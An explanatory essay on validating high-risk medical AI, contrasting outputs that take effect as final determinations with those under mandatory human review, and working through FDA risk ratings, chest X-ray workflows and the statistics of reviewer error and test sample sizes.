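# Human review or automated final decisions: the validation each requires in high-risk AI

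## What makes an AI output a final determination

Hospitals and drug companies use AI models, usually programs that learned a task from examples, to read scans, sort patients by risk and inspect products. In some of these uses a qualified person examines each output before it affects anyone, while in others the output takes effect without that review. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) describes a hypothetical trial of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. A model alone sorts the participants into those who stay in hospital for 24 hours after a dose and those who go home. If it wrongly rates someone as low risk, that person could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

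Regulators tend to want more evidence about a model in that position. The FDA recommends stricter performance criteria as risk rises, and it rates risk partly by model influence, meaning how much the output weighs against the other evidence. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft on AI in medicine factories from an international scheme of manufacturing inspectorates, allows for the reverse case. A company may have tested a model less because a human operator makes the decision, and it must then monitor that operator's training and performance as it would for any manual process. (The European Medicines Agency was still gathering expert input on the annex at a workshop in summer 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.)

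All of this assumes we can tell whether a person really decides if an output takes effect. That is harder than it sounds, and the usual terms don't help much.

### One X-ray, five arrangements

The same model can label chest X-rays as normal or abnormal in settings that differ only in who acts on its output.

| Arrangement | What happens to an X-ray with the label "normal" | Does a person examine it first? |
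|---|---|---|
| Assisted reading | A radiologist reads the image and writes the report, with the label in view | Always |
| Required approval | The software drafts a report; a radiologist must accept, change or reject it before it goes out | Always |
| Time-limited objection | The report goes out after an hour unless a clinician stops it | Only if someone opens it in time |
| Audit afterwards | The report goes out at once; radiologists later re-read a sample | No |
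| No review | The report goes out at once and nobody re-reads it | No |

A *final determination* is an output that decides what happens to a case without a person examining that case first. A *mandatory human check* is a step in which a qualified person must examine each output and accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. The simplest such check is required approval. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes an example, software that drafts chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. Assisted reading goes further, because the radiologist does the whole reading and uses the output only as additional information. AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software* describes a product of this kind, which highlights suspicious regions for the clinician.

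Time-limited objection is awkward to classify because the AI output stands unless a clinician objects within a set period, such as an hour. A clinician who doesn't object may have reviewed the report and agreed, or may never have opened it. The workflow treats both cases the same way, so review is optional, and the AI output is final for any report that nobody opened in time.

An audit after reports have gone out measures how often the model errs and can protect later patients, but it comes too late to be a check on the case itself. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the data-protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives 10% as an example sampling rate for decision logs. With random sampling at that rate, about nine in ten wrong reports would never be re-read.

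Sampling can also happen before an output takes effect, which makes it necessary to define the "case". In another FDA example, an AI system inspects the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug, and the manufacturer independently measures a sample from each batch as part of release testing. The release of a batch therefore doesn't depend on the model alone, although any vial outside the sample gets no other individual check.

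### Automated, autonomous, in the loop, on the loop

*Automated* describes how an output comes about. In AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's scheme for classifying AI in billing codes, the word covers the algorithm's work in getting from input to output. All five arrangements are automated in that sense. (Data-protection law gives "automated decision" a meaning of its own, tied to the effects on the person concerned.)

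*Autonomous* is a worse term, because it is used for opposite ends of the table. The AMA's scheme has three autonomous levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a physician must implement or reject it, which is required approval. Level II allows a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a physician intervenes. In radiology, by contrast, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) uses "autonomous" for reporting with no human input. A hospital buying "autonomous" software can therefore tell little from the label about whether anyone will see the case. The AMA's panel revised its scheme in May 2026, partly because physicians wanted clearer guidance on when software output could stand without their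 interpretation, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

*Human in the loop* has a strict meaning and a loose one. Under the strict meaning, in the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the application cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation. The looser meaning comes from an EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines. Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* reports that the group defined the term as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, and added that this is often neither possible nor desirable. A system whose output takes effect unless a person objects within a set time meets the group's definition but not the strict one, because the person can intervene but doesn't have to. PIC/S's draft also leaves the requirement open, since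 human review "may" extend to every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company tested the model.

*Human on the loop* means that people mainly supervise and take part in few or no decisions. Auditing decisions afterwards fits that description, as does giving reviewers a limited time to object when they are busy.

Researchers have ranked such arrangements since at least 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels of automation. Their scale already separates a computer that acts if the human approves from one that gives the human a limited time to veto. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces the scale but objects that a single scale suggests more automation must always bring less human control. The objection is fair, since a hospital can automate the whole analysis of an image and still require a radiologist's approval. The table above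 therefore orders arrangements only by whether a person examines the case before the output takes effect.

### Measuring whether the model is right

*Validation* means gathering evidence that a system performs well enough for its stated use. Machine-learning engineers often use the word for a development step in which they compare versions of a model and adjust settings. The FDA avoids that usage, but PIC/S's glossary follows it, so its "validation dataset" is used during development and its "test dataset" provides the evidence about the finished model.

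*Test data* are cases that played no part in building the model. If developers score a model on images it learned from, the score may reflect memorization. PIC/S's draft therefore recommends that people who build a model never have access to test data split from the same pool as the training data, and that access controls and logs support this restriction. Each test case also needs a correct answer to score against. The best available answer is called the *reference standard*. For an X-ray, it might be the agreed opinion of several experts or the result of a more detailed scan.

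Suppose a hospital tests its model on 100 chest X-rays. According to the reference standard, 20 are abnormal and 80 are normal. The model flags 19 of the 20 abnormal images and misses one. It correctly labels 56 of the 80 normal images and wrongly flags the other 24.

*Sensitivity* is the share of abnormal cases that the model flags, here 19 out of 20, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of normal cases that it labels normal, here 56 out of 80, or 70%. Developers can usually trade one for the other by moving the threshold at which the model flags an image.

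The 95% sensitivity was measured on only 20 abnormal images, and another 20 might have given a different figure. A *confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of the 95% intervals calculated would contain the true value. For 19 out of 20 images, the interval runs from roughly 75% to almost 100%. For 190 out of 200, the measured sensitivity is the same, but the interval narrows to roughly 91% to 98%. Adding normal images would not narrow it. This is why PIC/S's draft calls for enough cases in every subgroup as well as in the whole test set.

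A *confidence score* is the model's estimate of how certain a single output is. PIC/S's draft suggests that companies consider labelling an output "undecided" when the score is very low. If the workflow then sends the undecided case to a person, that is a *referral*.

*Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities*, a 2022 cohort study, measured a commercial AI system's *standalone performance*, its accuracy with no person correcting it, and *team performance*, the accuracy of physicians using it. Tested against a reference standard in 6,006 patients who had had both a chest X-ray and a CT scan, the system had an average sensitivity of 88.5% and an average specificity of 72.3%. Twelve physicians also read 230 of the X-rays twice, four weeks apart, with and without the AI. Their average score on a common summary measure, where 0.5 is guessing and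 1 is perfect, rose from 0.861 to 0.886 with the AI's help. Team performance is what matters to the patient when a person must check the AI's output, but only standalone performance applies when that output is the final determination.

### Three hard cases

Nash and colleagues propose a workflow for British hospitals in which software reports normal chest X-rays by itself and radiologists read the rest. If the 100 test images went through this workflow, radiologists would receive 43 and could correct the 24 false alarms among them. The other 57 would be reported as normal, including one abnormal image that the model missed. The software's output is therefore a final determination only when it is "normal", because radiologists read every image it marks "abnormal".

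With this split, missed abnormalities reach patients uncorrected, while false alarms take up radiologists' time. Developers targeting this use therefore set the threshold for very high sensitivity. Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivities above 99% but specificities between 28% and 67%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, a share within the 1% to 20% range that *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports. At 99% sensitivity, the AI would miss one abnormal image, and radiologists would still read about 400 to 750 of the 1,000, depending on the specificity.

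An AI output can be final for a particular question even though the doctor who ordered the X-ray still sees the patient. Once the report goes out, the question of whether the image shows anything abnormal is settled unless somebody has a reason to reopen it. The doctor still decides what should happen to the patient. Nash and colleagues point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even after a normal X-ray, and their workflow lets clinicians request a radiologist's review. The FDA's term *context of use* means the stated role and scope of a model in answering a particular question, including what other evidence people use with it.

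Even the word "normal" needs a definition. Nash and colleagues describe a study that separated normal X-rays from "unremarkable" ones with minor findings. If a hospital lets the software clear both groups instead of only the normal one, more of the software's outputs become final determinations, though its accuracy on each image stays the same.

If a clinician must approve every output but the screen shows only "abnormality score 0.08" and an approve button, human approval is required on paper. But without the image or some other knowledge of the patient, the clinician has no grounds for disagreeing with the score, so it is hard to see what they could be examining.

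EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concludes that when a person accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the process is in effect automated. The paper disclaims any legal interpretation and does not say that every recommendation system is an automated decision-maker. Its checklist sets out what a reviewer needs, including the reasoning for each decision under review, the authority to override it and a realistic amount of time. The Dutch data-protection authority goes further on evidence, saying that assessors must consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

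A workable test is whether the reviewer has enough information to justify a different answer. If not, the AI output is final, even if the reviewer has to click to approve it. The same screen might pass this test if the reviewer is a doctor who examined the patient that morning. A reviewer who has the image can check the score, but may still follow it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion against other evidence. How often this happens has to be measured.

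*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* distinguishes tools that move urgent X-rays up the radiologist's list from tools that take normal ones off it. Medical Device Network describes a recently cleared product of the first kind, which prioritises emergencies such as a collapsed lung. With these tools a radiologist is still meant to read every X-ray, but those low on the list may go unread if nobody finishes it.

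Suppose a department receives 100 X-rays a day and has staff to read 90. If radiologists always start at the top of the AI's ranking, the ten lowest-ranked images wait, and the next day's higher-ranked arrivals overtake them. After a month, 300 images are unread, and nothing in the workflow ensures that anyone will get to them. A low rank has then become a final determination, although nobody designed it to be one. Shortages on this scale are realistic. Nash and colleagues give an estimate of 330,000 X-rays in the UK waiting more than 30 days for a report, a backlog they attribute to a lack of radiologists and not to ranking software.

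Requiring a radiologist to read every image within a set time, whatever its rank, would restore the check. The time limit has to suit the disease, because reading an image of a collapsed lung after 30 days is closer to an audit than a check.

### Where finality sits

The X-ray model was the same in all of these cases, but whether its output was final depended on which answer it gave, what the reviewer could see, and, in the queue, how many radiologists came to work. Finality therefore depends on the workflow and can differ from one answer to the next, so a label on the software can't establish it. PIC/S's draft comes close to this view for factories. It puts the whole process under change control along with the model, so a company must consider retesting after a change to either. By the same logic, a hospital that cuts its evening radiology shift may turn a sorting tool into one that makes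 final decisions, without any change to the code. A proper description of such a system lists each answer it can give and, for each one, who examines the case before the answer takes effect, with what evidence, and by when.

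## How influence and consequence set a model's risk

How much evidence an automated decision needs depends on its consequences as well as on whether it is final. A program that decides alone who leaves hospital needs more rigorous testing than one that decides who gets a text-message reminder, though both decisions are final. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 proposes a way to rate this difference in risk. The draft covers AI models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality for a regulatory decision. It excludes drug discovery and office tasks such as drafting a submission, and its recommendations are not binding.

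No final version had appeared in public sources up to September 2026. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency's web page on the subject, lists the guidance as a draft, and a law firm's client alert of August 2026, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), also calls it one. Departures at the top of the agency may slow things further. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, quotes Tala Fakhouri, a contact person on the draft, as saying that the leadership of agency-wide AI work was now unclear. The main ideas look fairly safe all the same. A risk-based approach and a clear context of use both appear in the FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, ten principles that the agency developed with the European Medicines Agency and published in January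 2026. (Anyone searching for a final text should know that the FDA (2026) has begun to write "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence".)

### From a question to a rating

The draft has seven steps, and the first three produce the rating. The company running the study or making the drug first states the *question of interest*, which is the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses. It then describes the model's context of use.

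The third step rates *model risk*, the possibility that an output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. A matrix combines two ratings, *model influence* and *decision consequence*, and model risk rises as either one rises. Model influence is the weight of the output against the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the answer were wrong, and the FDA wants companies to consider both the severity of the harm and its probability. Because both ratings depend on how the software is used, the same code can be low-risk in one trial and high-risk in another.

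Companies have to rate influence and consequence independently. The FDA tells them to judge the consequence from the question alone, regardless of how they use the model. A company therefore can't justify a lower consequence rating by saying that a physician will check the model's answer, though that check may lower the influence rating.

### Drug A and Drug B

The FDA works through two hypothetical cases, the hospital-stay trial and the vial inspection from the previous section.

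| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which participants are at low risk and can go home after a dose? | Do the vials meet the specification for fill volume? |
| What the model does | Predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and lab values | Looks for deviations in images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | Measured volume of a sample from each batch |
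| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

In earlier trials of Drug A, every participant stayed for the full 24 hours, and the data showed that some had been at low risk. The model's decision is final whether it keeps a participant in hospital or sends them home. A participant wrongly kept in hospital loses only a day, so the consequence rating is high because the model could send home someone who needed monitoring.

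The consequence is also high for Drug B, which comes in vials that hold several doses. If a vial contains too little, a nurse may be unable to draw up the labelled amount or may combine several vials to make one dose, and either can lead to a medication error.

The FDA rates the model's influence as low because of the measured sample, and a human reviewer plays no part in the rating. Yet for any vial outside the sample, the model's output is a final determination. The low rating makes sense for deciding whether to release the batch, but less sense for a single vial.

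How much the sample helps depends on how many vials the fault affects. Suppose a batch has 10,000 vials and the manufacturer measures 20 at random (the FDA gives no numbers). If a badly set pump underfills a third of the batch, the chance that all 20 sampled vials are good is about 3 in 10,000, so the manufacturer will almost certainly notice even if the model misses the problem. If a sticking valve underfills only 1% of the vials, the sample contains no bad vial about 82% of the time. In that case, the 100 underfilled vials will reach patients unless the model detects the problem. I expect a careful manufacturer to say which of these faults the model is meant to catch before rating its influence as low.

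The two examples also show how far a human check could reduce the rating for Drug A. If a physician examined each participant before discharge and gathered useful new evidence, the model's influence might fall as low as it is for Drug B. The consequence would stay high because it depends only on the question, so the model risk would fall only to medium, as with Drug B, even with an excellent reviewer.

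A model's risk rating determines how much information a company must provide. The FDA may request minimal information for certain low-risk models, while for high-risk models it may request everything on its list and additional information.

### When the evidence falls short

At step seven, the company or the FDA may conclude that the evidence isn't good enough for the model's risk. The FDA lists five possible responses. Its examples stop at step three, so the applications to Drug A below are only illustrations.

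- **Add other types of evidence**, which lowers the model's influence. The company could take a blood sample some hours after the dose and send a participant home only if that result is also reassuring.
- **Assess the model more rigorously, or add development data.** The company could test the model on participants from another trial, or train it on more people who had the reaction.
- **Add controls that reduce the risk.** Participants could go home with a wearable monitor and stay within a short drive of the hospital.
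- **Change the modelling approach.** A different kind of model might separate the two groups better.
- **Reject or revise the context of use.** Everyone could stay for 24 hours as before, with the model deciding only who gets the closest observation.

Of the responses on this list, only adding evidence expressly lowers the influence rating. The company can leave the model unchanged and rely on it less. That seems reasonable, since participants depend on the whole decision, not just the model. It also gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer, because a reviewer is often easier to arrange than a new test.

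However, the extra evidence must catch the model's mistakes, which the definition of influence doesn't quite capture. Suppose the model wrongly clears four people who would go on to have the reaction. If a blood test detects nine in ten such people, regardless of what the model concluded, then on average fewer than one of the four goes home. But if the test mostly repeats a lab value the model already used, the test may well miss the same four people. In both cases, the company could truthfully say that the model is one of two sources of evidence. The FDA does describe the measurement of Drug B's vials as independent, and I think independence matters at least as much as the number of sources.

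### Where the scheme came from, and its relatives in device regulation

The FDA took the ideas behind the first three steps from ASME V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for assessing computer models of medical devices. Engineers wrote it for physics-based models, which use known equations to calculate results such as how far a metal implant bends under a load. People who use these models can often test a real implant on a bench too, and then have to decide how much of that testing the simulation may replace. This origin probably explains why the FDA defines influence as a share of the evidence, without mentioning human oversight.

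The agency borrowed only the high-level concepts. An AI model that learned from examples usually has no equations that an engineer could check against the laws of physics, so a company has to rely more on test cases.

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published a separate two-factor scheme for categorizing the risk of software that is a medical device in its own right. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is (critical, serious or non-serious) and what the software's information is for. The information may *inform* care by giving a clinician background or options, *drive* care by guiding the next test or treatment, or *diagnose or treat*, meaning that someone will act on it immediately or soon. Software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition falls in category IV, the highest. Software that only informs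 care in a critical condition falls in category II, as does software that diagnoses a non-serious one.

These categories only partly match the distinction between a final determination and a mandatory human check. Software that ranks X-rays by urgency would usually count as driving care, one level below diagnosis. In the understaffed department from the previous section, nobody ever reached the bottom of the list, so a low rank was in effect a final decision. The software would still fall into the same category in both departments because its purpose was the same.

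A newer proposal puts supervision directly into the rating. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of August 2026, concerns devices built on AI that generates text or other content. The agency stresses that the paper is for discussion only and is not even draft guidance. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), it describes four levels of activity:

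1. giving information without directing anyone, such as a risk score for a future heart attack;
2. giving information that directs an action, such as strongly urging a patient to seek emergency care;
3. taking an action under a health professional's supervision;
4. taking an action fully autonomously.

The second axis is the harm that relying on a wrong output could cause. Prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat therefore carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

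Covington calls this conceptually similar to the drug draft. It is, but the three schemes treat a human reviewer differently.

| Scheme | How it rates the software's role | What adding a reviewer can change |
|---|---|---|
| FDA drug draft | Weight of the output against other evidence | Influence falls if the reviewer contributes evidence |
| International device categories | Purpose of the information | Nothing, unless the purpose changes too |
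| FDA device discussion paper | How directive or independent the activity is | An action moves from "fully autonomous" to "supervised" |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) endorses rating both independence and consequence, as the device paper does, but asks the FDA to refine the scheme. Covington points out that the device paper doesn't say what level of scrutiny each part of the matrix would bring.

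### Judgement, and reviewers who exist only on paper

The drug draft has no numerical cut-offs for "low" or "high". The FDA says that rating model risk takes expertise and judgement from both the company and the agency. Sensible assessors could disagree. If Drug A's reaction were life-threatening but affected one participant in 5,000, one might rate the consequence high because the reaction is severe and another medium because it is rare.

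The wording of the question can also change how much influence a model appears to have. If the question is "Which participants can go home?", the Drug A model is the only evidence. If it is "Is Drug A safe enough to approve?", the model is a small part of the evidence and its influence would look low, even though the same participants would go home. The company writes the first draft of the question and has an interest in a low rating.

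I don't think numerical cut-offs would solve this, because someone would still have to choose the question. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss their question, context of use and risk rating with the agency before they carry out their plan. This can correct a badly framed question, but it works less well if the description of the workflow is misleading.

Suppose the Drug A model rates 120 participants as low risk and is wrong about four of them. The company then requires an investigator to approve every discharge. Her screen shows a participant number, the words "low risk" and an approve button, and she has never examined the participants. The company can write that the investigator decides and the model only advises, and it may rate the model's influence as medium. She approves all 120 discharges, including those of the four participants the model rated wrongly.

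Under the FDA's definition, the model's influence hasn't changed, because influence depends on what other evidence bears on the question, and this investigator added none. A blood test would lower the influence even without a reviewer, as the sample does for Drug B. The definition is therefore sound, and the weakness is in how a company could apply it. In the first three steps, the FDA doesn't ask a company to show that the other evidence ever changes a decision, although later in the draft it asks for tests of the person and the model together.

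The device paper's scheme looks more exposed to this problem, because "supervised" is one of its ratings and a device might receive it with only a nominal supervisor. The agency seems aware of the danger. Crowell & Moring report that it is considering rating some measurements and diagnostic tests higher on the consequence axis, because users often can't verify the basis for the output. The agency is also asking whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to patients any less directive.

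The FDA has insisted on review in drug manufacturing without saying how much is enough. In an April 2026 warning letter to a company that had used AI to write specifications and procedures, it said that an authorised person in the firm's quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) asks how much review this requires, and whether a more reliable tool would need less. Read literally, the requirement also seems to conflict with Drug B, where the model passes most vials without anyone looking at them. The letter was about documents, so the FDA may not have meant it to cover inspection systems.

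A company could test its influence rating by reviewing past cases and counting how often the other evidence led to a different decision from the model's. For Drug B this is easy, because a measured volume either agrees with the model or doesn't. Counting a reviewer's disagreements is less informative. An investigator who approves all 120 discharges may be paying no attention, or the model may have made no mistakes that day. To tell which, the company needs cases where it already knows the model is wrong.

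## Why removing the reviewer calls for more validation

Suppose a company does know which of its model's outputs are wrong, and finds that its reviewer corrects 60% of them. If it then removes the reviewer, those errors will take effect unless the model improves. That is the core of the case for asking more of a model that decides alone. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A reviewer corrects some of the model's errors.
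2. A model with a reviewer may therefore err more often than a model without one and still lead to the same share of wrong final decisions.
3. Without review, the model's own error rate is the final error rate.
4. The lower an error rate is, the more test cases it takes to demonstrate it.

If all four premises hold, a company that removes the reviewer needs a better model and a larger test to keep its final decisions as accurate as before. Two more premises support this conclusion: a model repeats its errors wherever people use it, and errors that nobody reviews may go unnoticed.

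An *acceptance criterion* is a performance level, fixed before testing, that a system must reach. Under PIC/S's draft annex, a model's criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. If that process was a model plus a reviewer, the model alone must perform at least as well as the two did together. The company must then know how well they performed together, which many companies may never have measured.

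The third premise follows from the definition of a final determination, and the fourth is a matter of statistics. Most of the argument's problems start with the first premise, which is a claim about how people behave.

### What a reviewer corrects and what a reviewer spoils

Three numbers determine the final error rate:

final error = m(1 − d) + (1 − m)f

Here *m* is the model's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer overturns. The first term covers the model's errors the reviewer leaves uncorrected, and the second covers the errors the reviewer introduces.

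A model that is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases makes 200 errors. (The percentages in this example are illustrative.) A reviewer with d = 60% and f = 0 corrects 120 of them and leaves 80, a final error rate of 0.8%. With d = 10% and f still 0, 180 errors remain, a rate of 1.8%.

Suppose d is 60% again, but the reviewer also wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs. This adds 98 errors to the 80 that remain, so the final error rate is again about 1.8%. A small f raises the error rate this much because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1.

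Review reduces the error rate only if md is larger than (1 − m)f. With m = 2% and d = 60%, f must be below about 1.2%. If a new version of the model cuts m to 0.2%, the limit on f drops to about 0.12%. A reviewer who reduced errors with the old version could therefore increase them with the new one while working in the same way.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model's true error rate is p, and a company tests it on n independent cases of the kind it will meet in use. The chance that it gets every case right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does get them all right, p is probably small, but the company needs to know how small. The usual answer is the 95% upper bound, the value of p at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

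(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the *rule of three*. If no errors appear in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

Showing an error rate of at most 2% therefore takes about 150 error-free cases, and showing at most 0.8% takes about 375. A company that wants 99% confidence has to replace the 3 with 4.6, which raises the second figure to about 575. (*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a general formula of this kind for early trials in which no patient has an adverse event.)

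The rule is familiar in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes using it when a feared side effect never appears in a drug's trials, and applies it separately to age and sex subgroups. A model that must meet the 0.8% limit in each of four subgroups would need about 1,500 error-free cases in total.

Together, the formula for final error and the rule of three show how many fewer test cases a company needs when a reviewer is present. Suppose the final error rate must not exceed 0.8% and the company already knows d and f.

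| Reviewer | Highest model error rate allowed | Error-free test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | about 375 |
| d = 60%, f = 0 | 2% | about 150 |
| d = 10%, f = 0 | 0.89% | about 340 |
| d = 60%, f = 0.5% | 0.76% | about 395 |
| d = 60%, f = 1% | None is low enough | Not possible |

When f is zero, the reviewer reduces the required test size by exactly the share d. When f is 0.5%, the model needs a slightly larger test than it would without a reviewer. In the last row, even a perfect model would fail, because the reviewer alone would raise the error rate to 1%.

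The third row covers the case where reviewers do little. If d is only 10%, removing the reviewer hardly changes what the model has to achieve. The reviewed model therefore needed nearly as much testing all along, and the company had no good reason to test it lightly. The small difference doesn't show that unreviewed models need less testing than regulators think.

### Why real tests are larger

A model can meet the limit and still fail the test. If its true error rate is exactly 0.8%, its chance of getting 375 correct answers in a row is only 5%. At 0.4%, half the limit, the chance is only about 22%. To have a 90% chance of passing, the model would need a true error rate of about 0.03%, nearly 30 times lower than the limit.

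A company can avoid this by testing more cases and allowing a few errors. It has to set the number of cases and the number of allowed errors in advance, since otherwise it could keep adding cases until the result looked good.

| Errors allowed | Cases to show at most 2% | Cases to show at most 0.8% | Chance that a model at half the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 375 | 22% |
| 2 | 315 | 785 | 39% |
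| 5 | 525 | 1,315 | 57% |
| 12 | 970 | 2,430 | 82% |

With a perfect score required, removing the reviewer costs 225 extra cases. With a realistic chance of passing, it costs about 1,460.

Also, most of the cases in a validation study may not count toward the required sample size. For software that clears normal chest X-rays, the dangerous error is a missed abnormality, which can only occur on an abnormal X-ray. If one X-ray in ten is abnormal, a hospital needs about 3,750 X-rays, each with a reference standard, to get 375 abnormal ones.

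### When reviewer and model miss the same cases

The reviewer's general accuracy is a good estimate of d only if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. In that case, a doctor who is right 90% of the time would catch about 90% of the model's errors. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that hospitals can't assume the mistakes are unrelated.

They work through a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases in which a clinician and a language model each make a diagnosis without seeing the other's. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of cases, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71%. In terms of the formula, the clinician is right in 90.5% of all cases but in only 80% of those the model gets wrong. This leaves about twice as many errors as the clinician's overall accuracy would suggest.

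Real comparisons show the same pattern. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger et al., 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases. Individual physicians listed the correct diagnosis in about 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed. The models are old (GPT-4 was one of them), and the physicians were making their own diagnoses, not reviewing a model's. Even so, the result supports the first premise as well as qualifying it, because physicians listed the correct diagnosis in about a third of the cases a model missed.

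The overlap can be much worse when cases are rare or difficult. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, intermediate physicians and senior physicians on 40 cases. The model got four wrong, and most physicians in both groups got the same four wrong. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with physicians on 150 primary-care cases. All five systems gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight cases, and every physician did too in seven of those eight. These numbers are small, but they come from the cases where a patient would most need a second opinion.

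Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson put 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite mammography as a medical example, since the tumours that radiologists find difficult to diagnose tend to be difficult for AI as well.

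So a company has to measure d on errors that the model makes, and a good model makes few. If m is 2%, a test of 1,000 cases yields about 20 errors. If the reviewer corrects 12 of them, the estimate of d is 60%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, and the final error rate could be from 0.4% to 1.2%. The 150 cases in the second row of the earlier table were calculated as if d were already known. Having a reviewer reduces the testing that the model needs, but testing the reviewer offsets part of that reduction.

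Records from daily use are a poor substitute for validation. Suppose a hospital's log shows that reviewers overturn 1.2% of outputs, always correctly. The model might be wrong in 2% of cases with reviewers catching 60% of the errors, or wrong in 12% with reviewers catching 10%. The log would look the same, but the final error rate would be 0.8% in the first case and 10.8% in the second. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows more generally that one human judgement per output usually can't establish a model's accuracy when the human's reliability is unknown.

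An assumption about the reviewer's success rate can also determine the outcome. *READY or Not* (2026) studied AI agents for business tasks and lowered only the assumed success rate of human review, from 90% to 80%. The share of cases that had to go to a person rose by an average of 23 percentage points. At 80%, no policy that let the agents handle any cases could reach a reliability above 77.5%.

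### When the model is more accurate than the reviewer

Once the model is more accurate than the person checking it, f becomes the main problem, though we have treated it as a minor one so far.

In the hypothetical audit by Amoei and colleagues, the model is wrong in 7.5% of cases and the clinician in 9.5%. If the clinician always overrules the model when they disagree, the final error rate is the clinician's own 9.5%, so patients would be better off without the review. The clinician corrects 80% of the model's errors but also overturns about 8.6% of its correct answers. A high d therefore does not show on its own that review reduces errors.

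Situations like this are no longer unusual. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those who could not, a difference that may be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians did not approve or reject finished outputs, so the trial gives no value for f, but it suggests that people can have access to a better source and gain little from it.

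A less accurate person can still contribute. Zöller and colleagues found that adding one physician to a language model improved the diagnosis, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. They combined the answers with a formula that gave more weight to the more accurate source, and nobody had a veto. A mandatory human check usually gives the reviewer the last word, so the reviewer also needs to know when to leave an output alone. Amoei and colleagues would send disagreements to an independent second clinician, which in their example means at least 140 of the 1,000 cases.

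The second premise fails where review adds more errors than it removes. The reviewed model would then need a lower error rate than the unreviewed one to reach the same final result, and accuracy would be a reason to remove the reviewer. Review may still be needed so that someone is accountable for the decision. Even where it isn't, the company would need strong evidence before removing the reviewer, because it has to show that the model alone outperforms the model and reviewer together on the cases that matter.

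### Errors that repeat and errors that nobody notices

Suppose a certain metal implant causes a model to label abnormal chest X-rays as normal. If 50 hospitals use the model and each sees 20 patients a year with the implant and an abnormal X-ray, the model misses all 1,000. Radiologists would miss some of these patients too, but they wouldn't all make the same mistake, and one of them might warn the rest.

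PIC/S's draft covers only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs, and it bars other kinds from critical uses in medicine factories. This makes a model easier to test, but it also means that running the model again on the same image will repeat any mistake.

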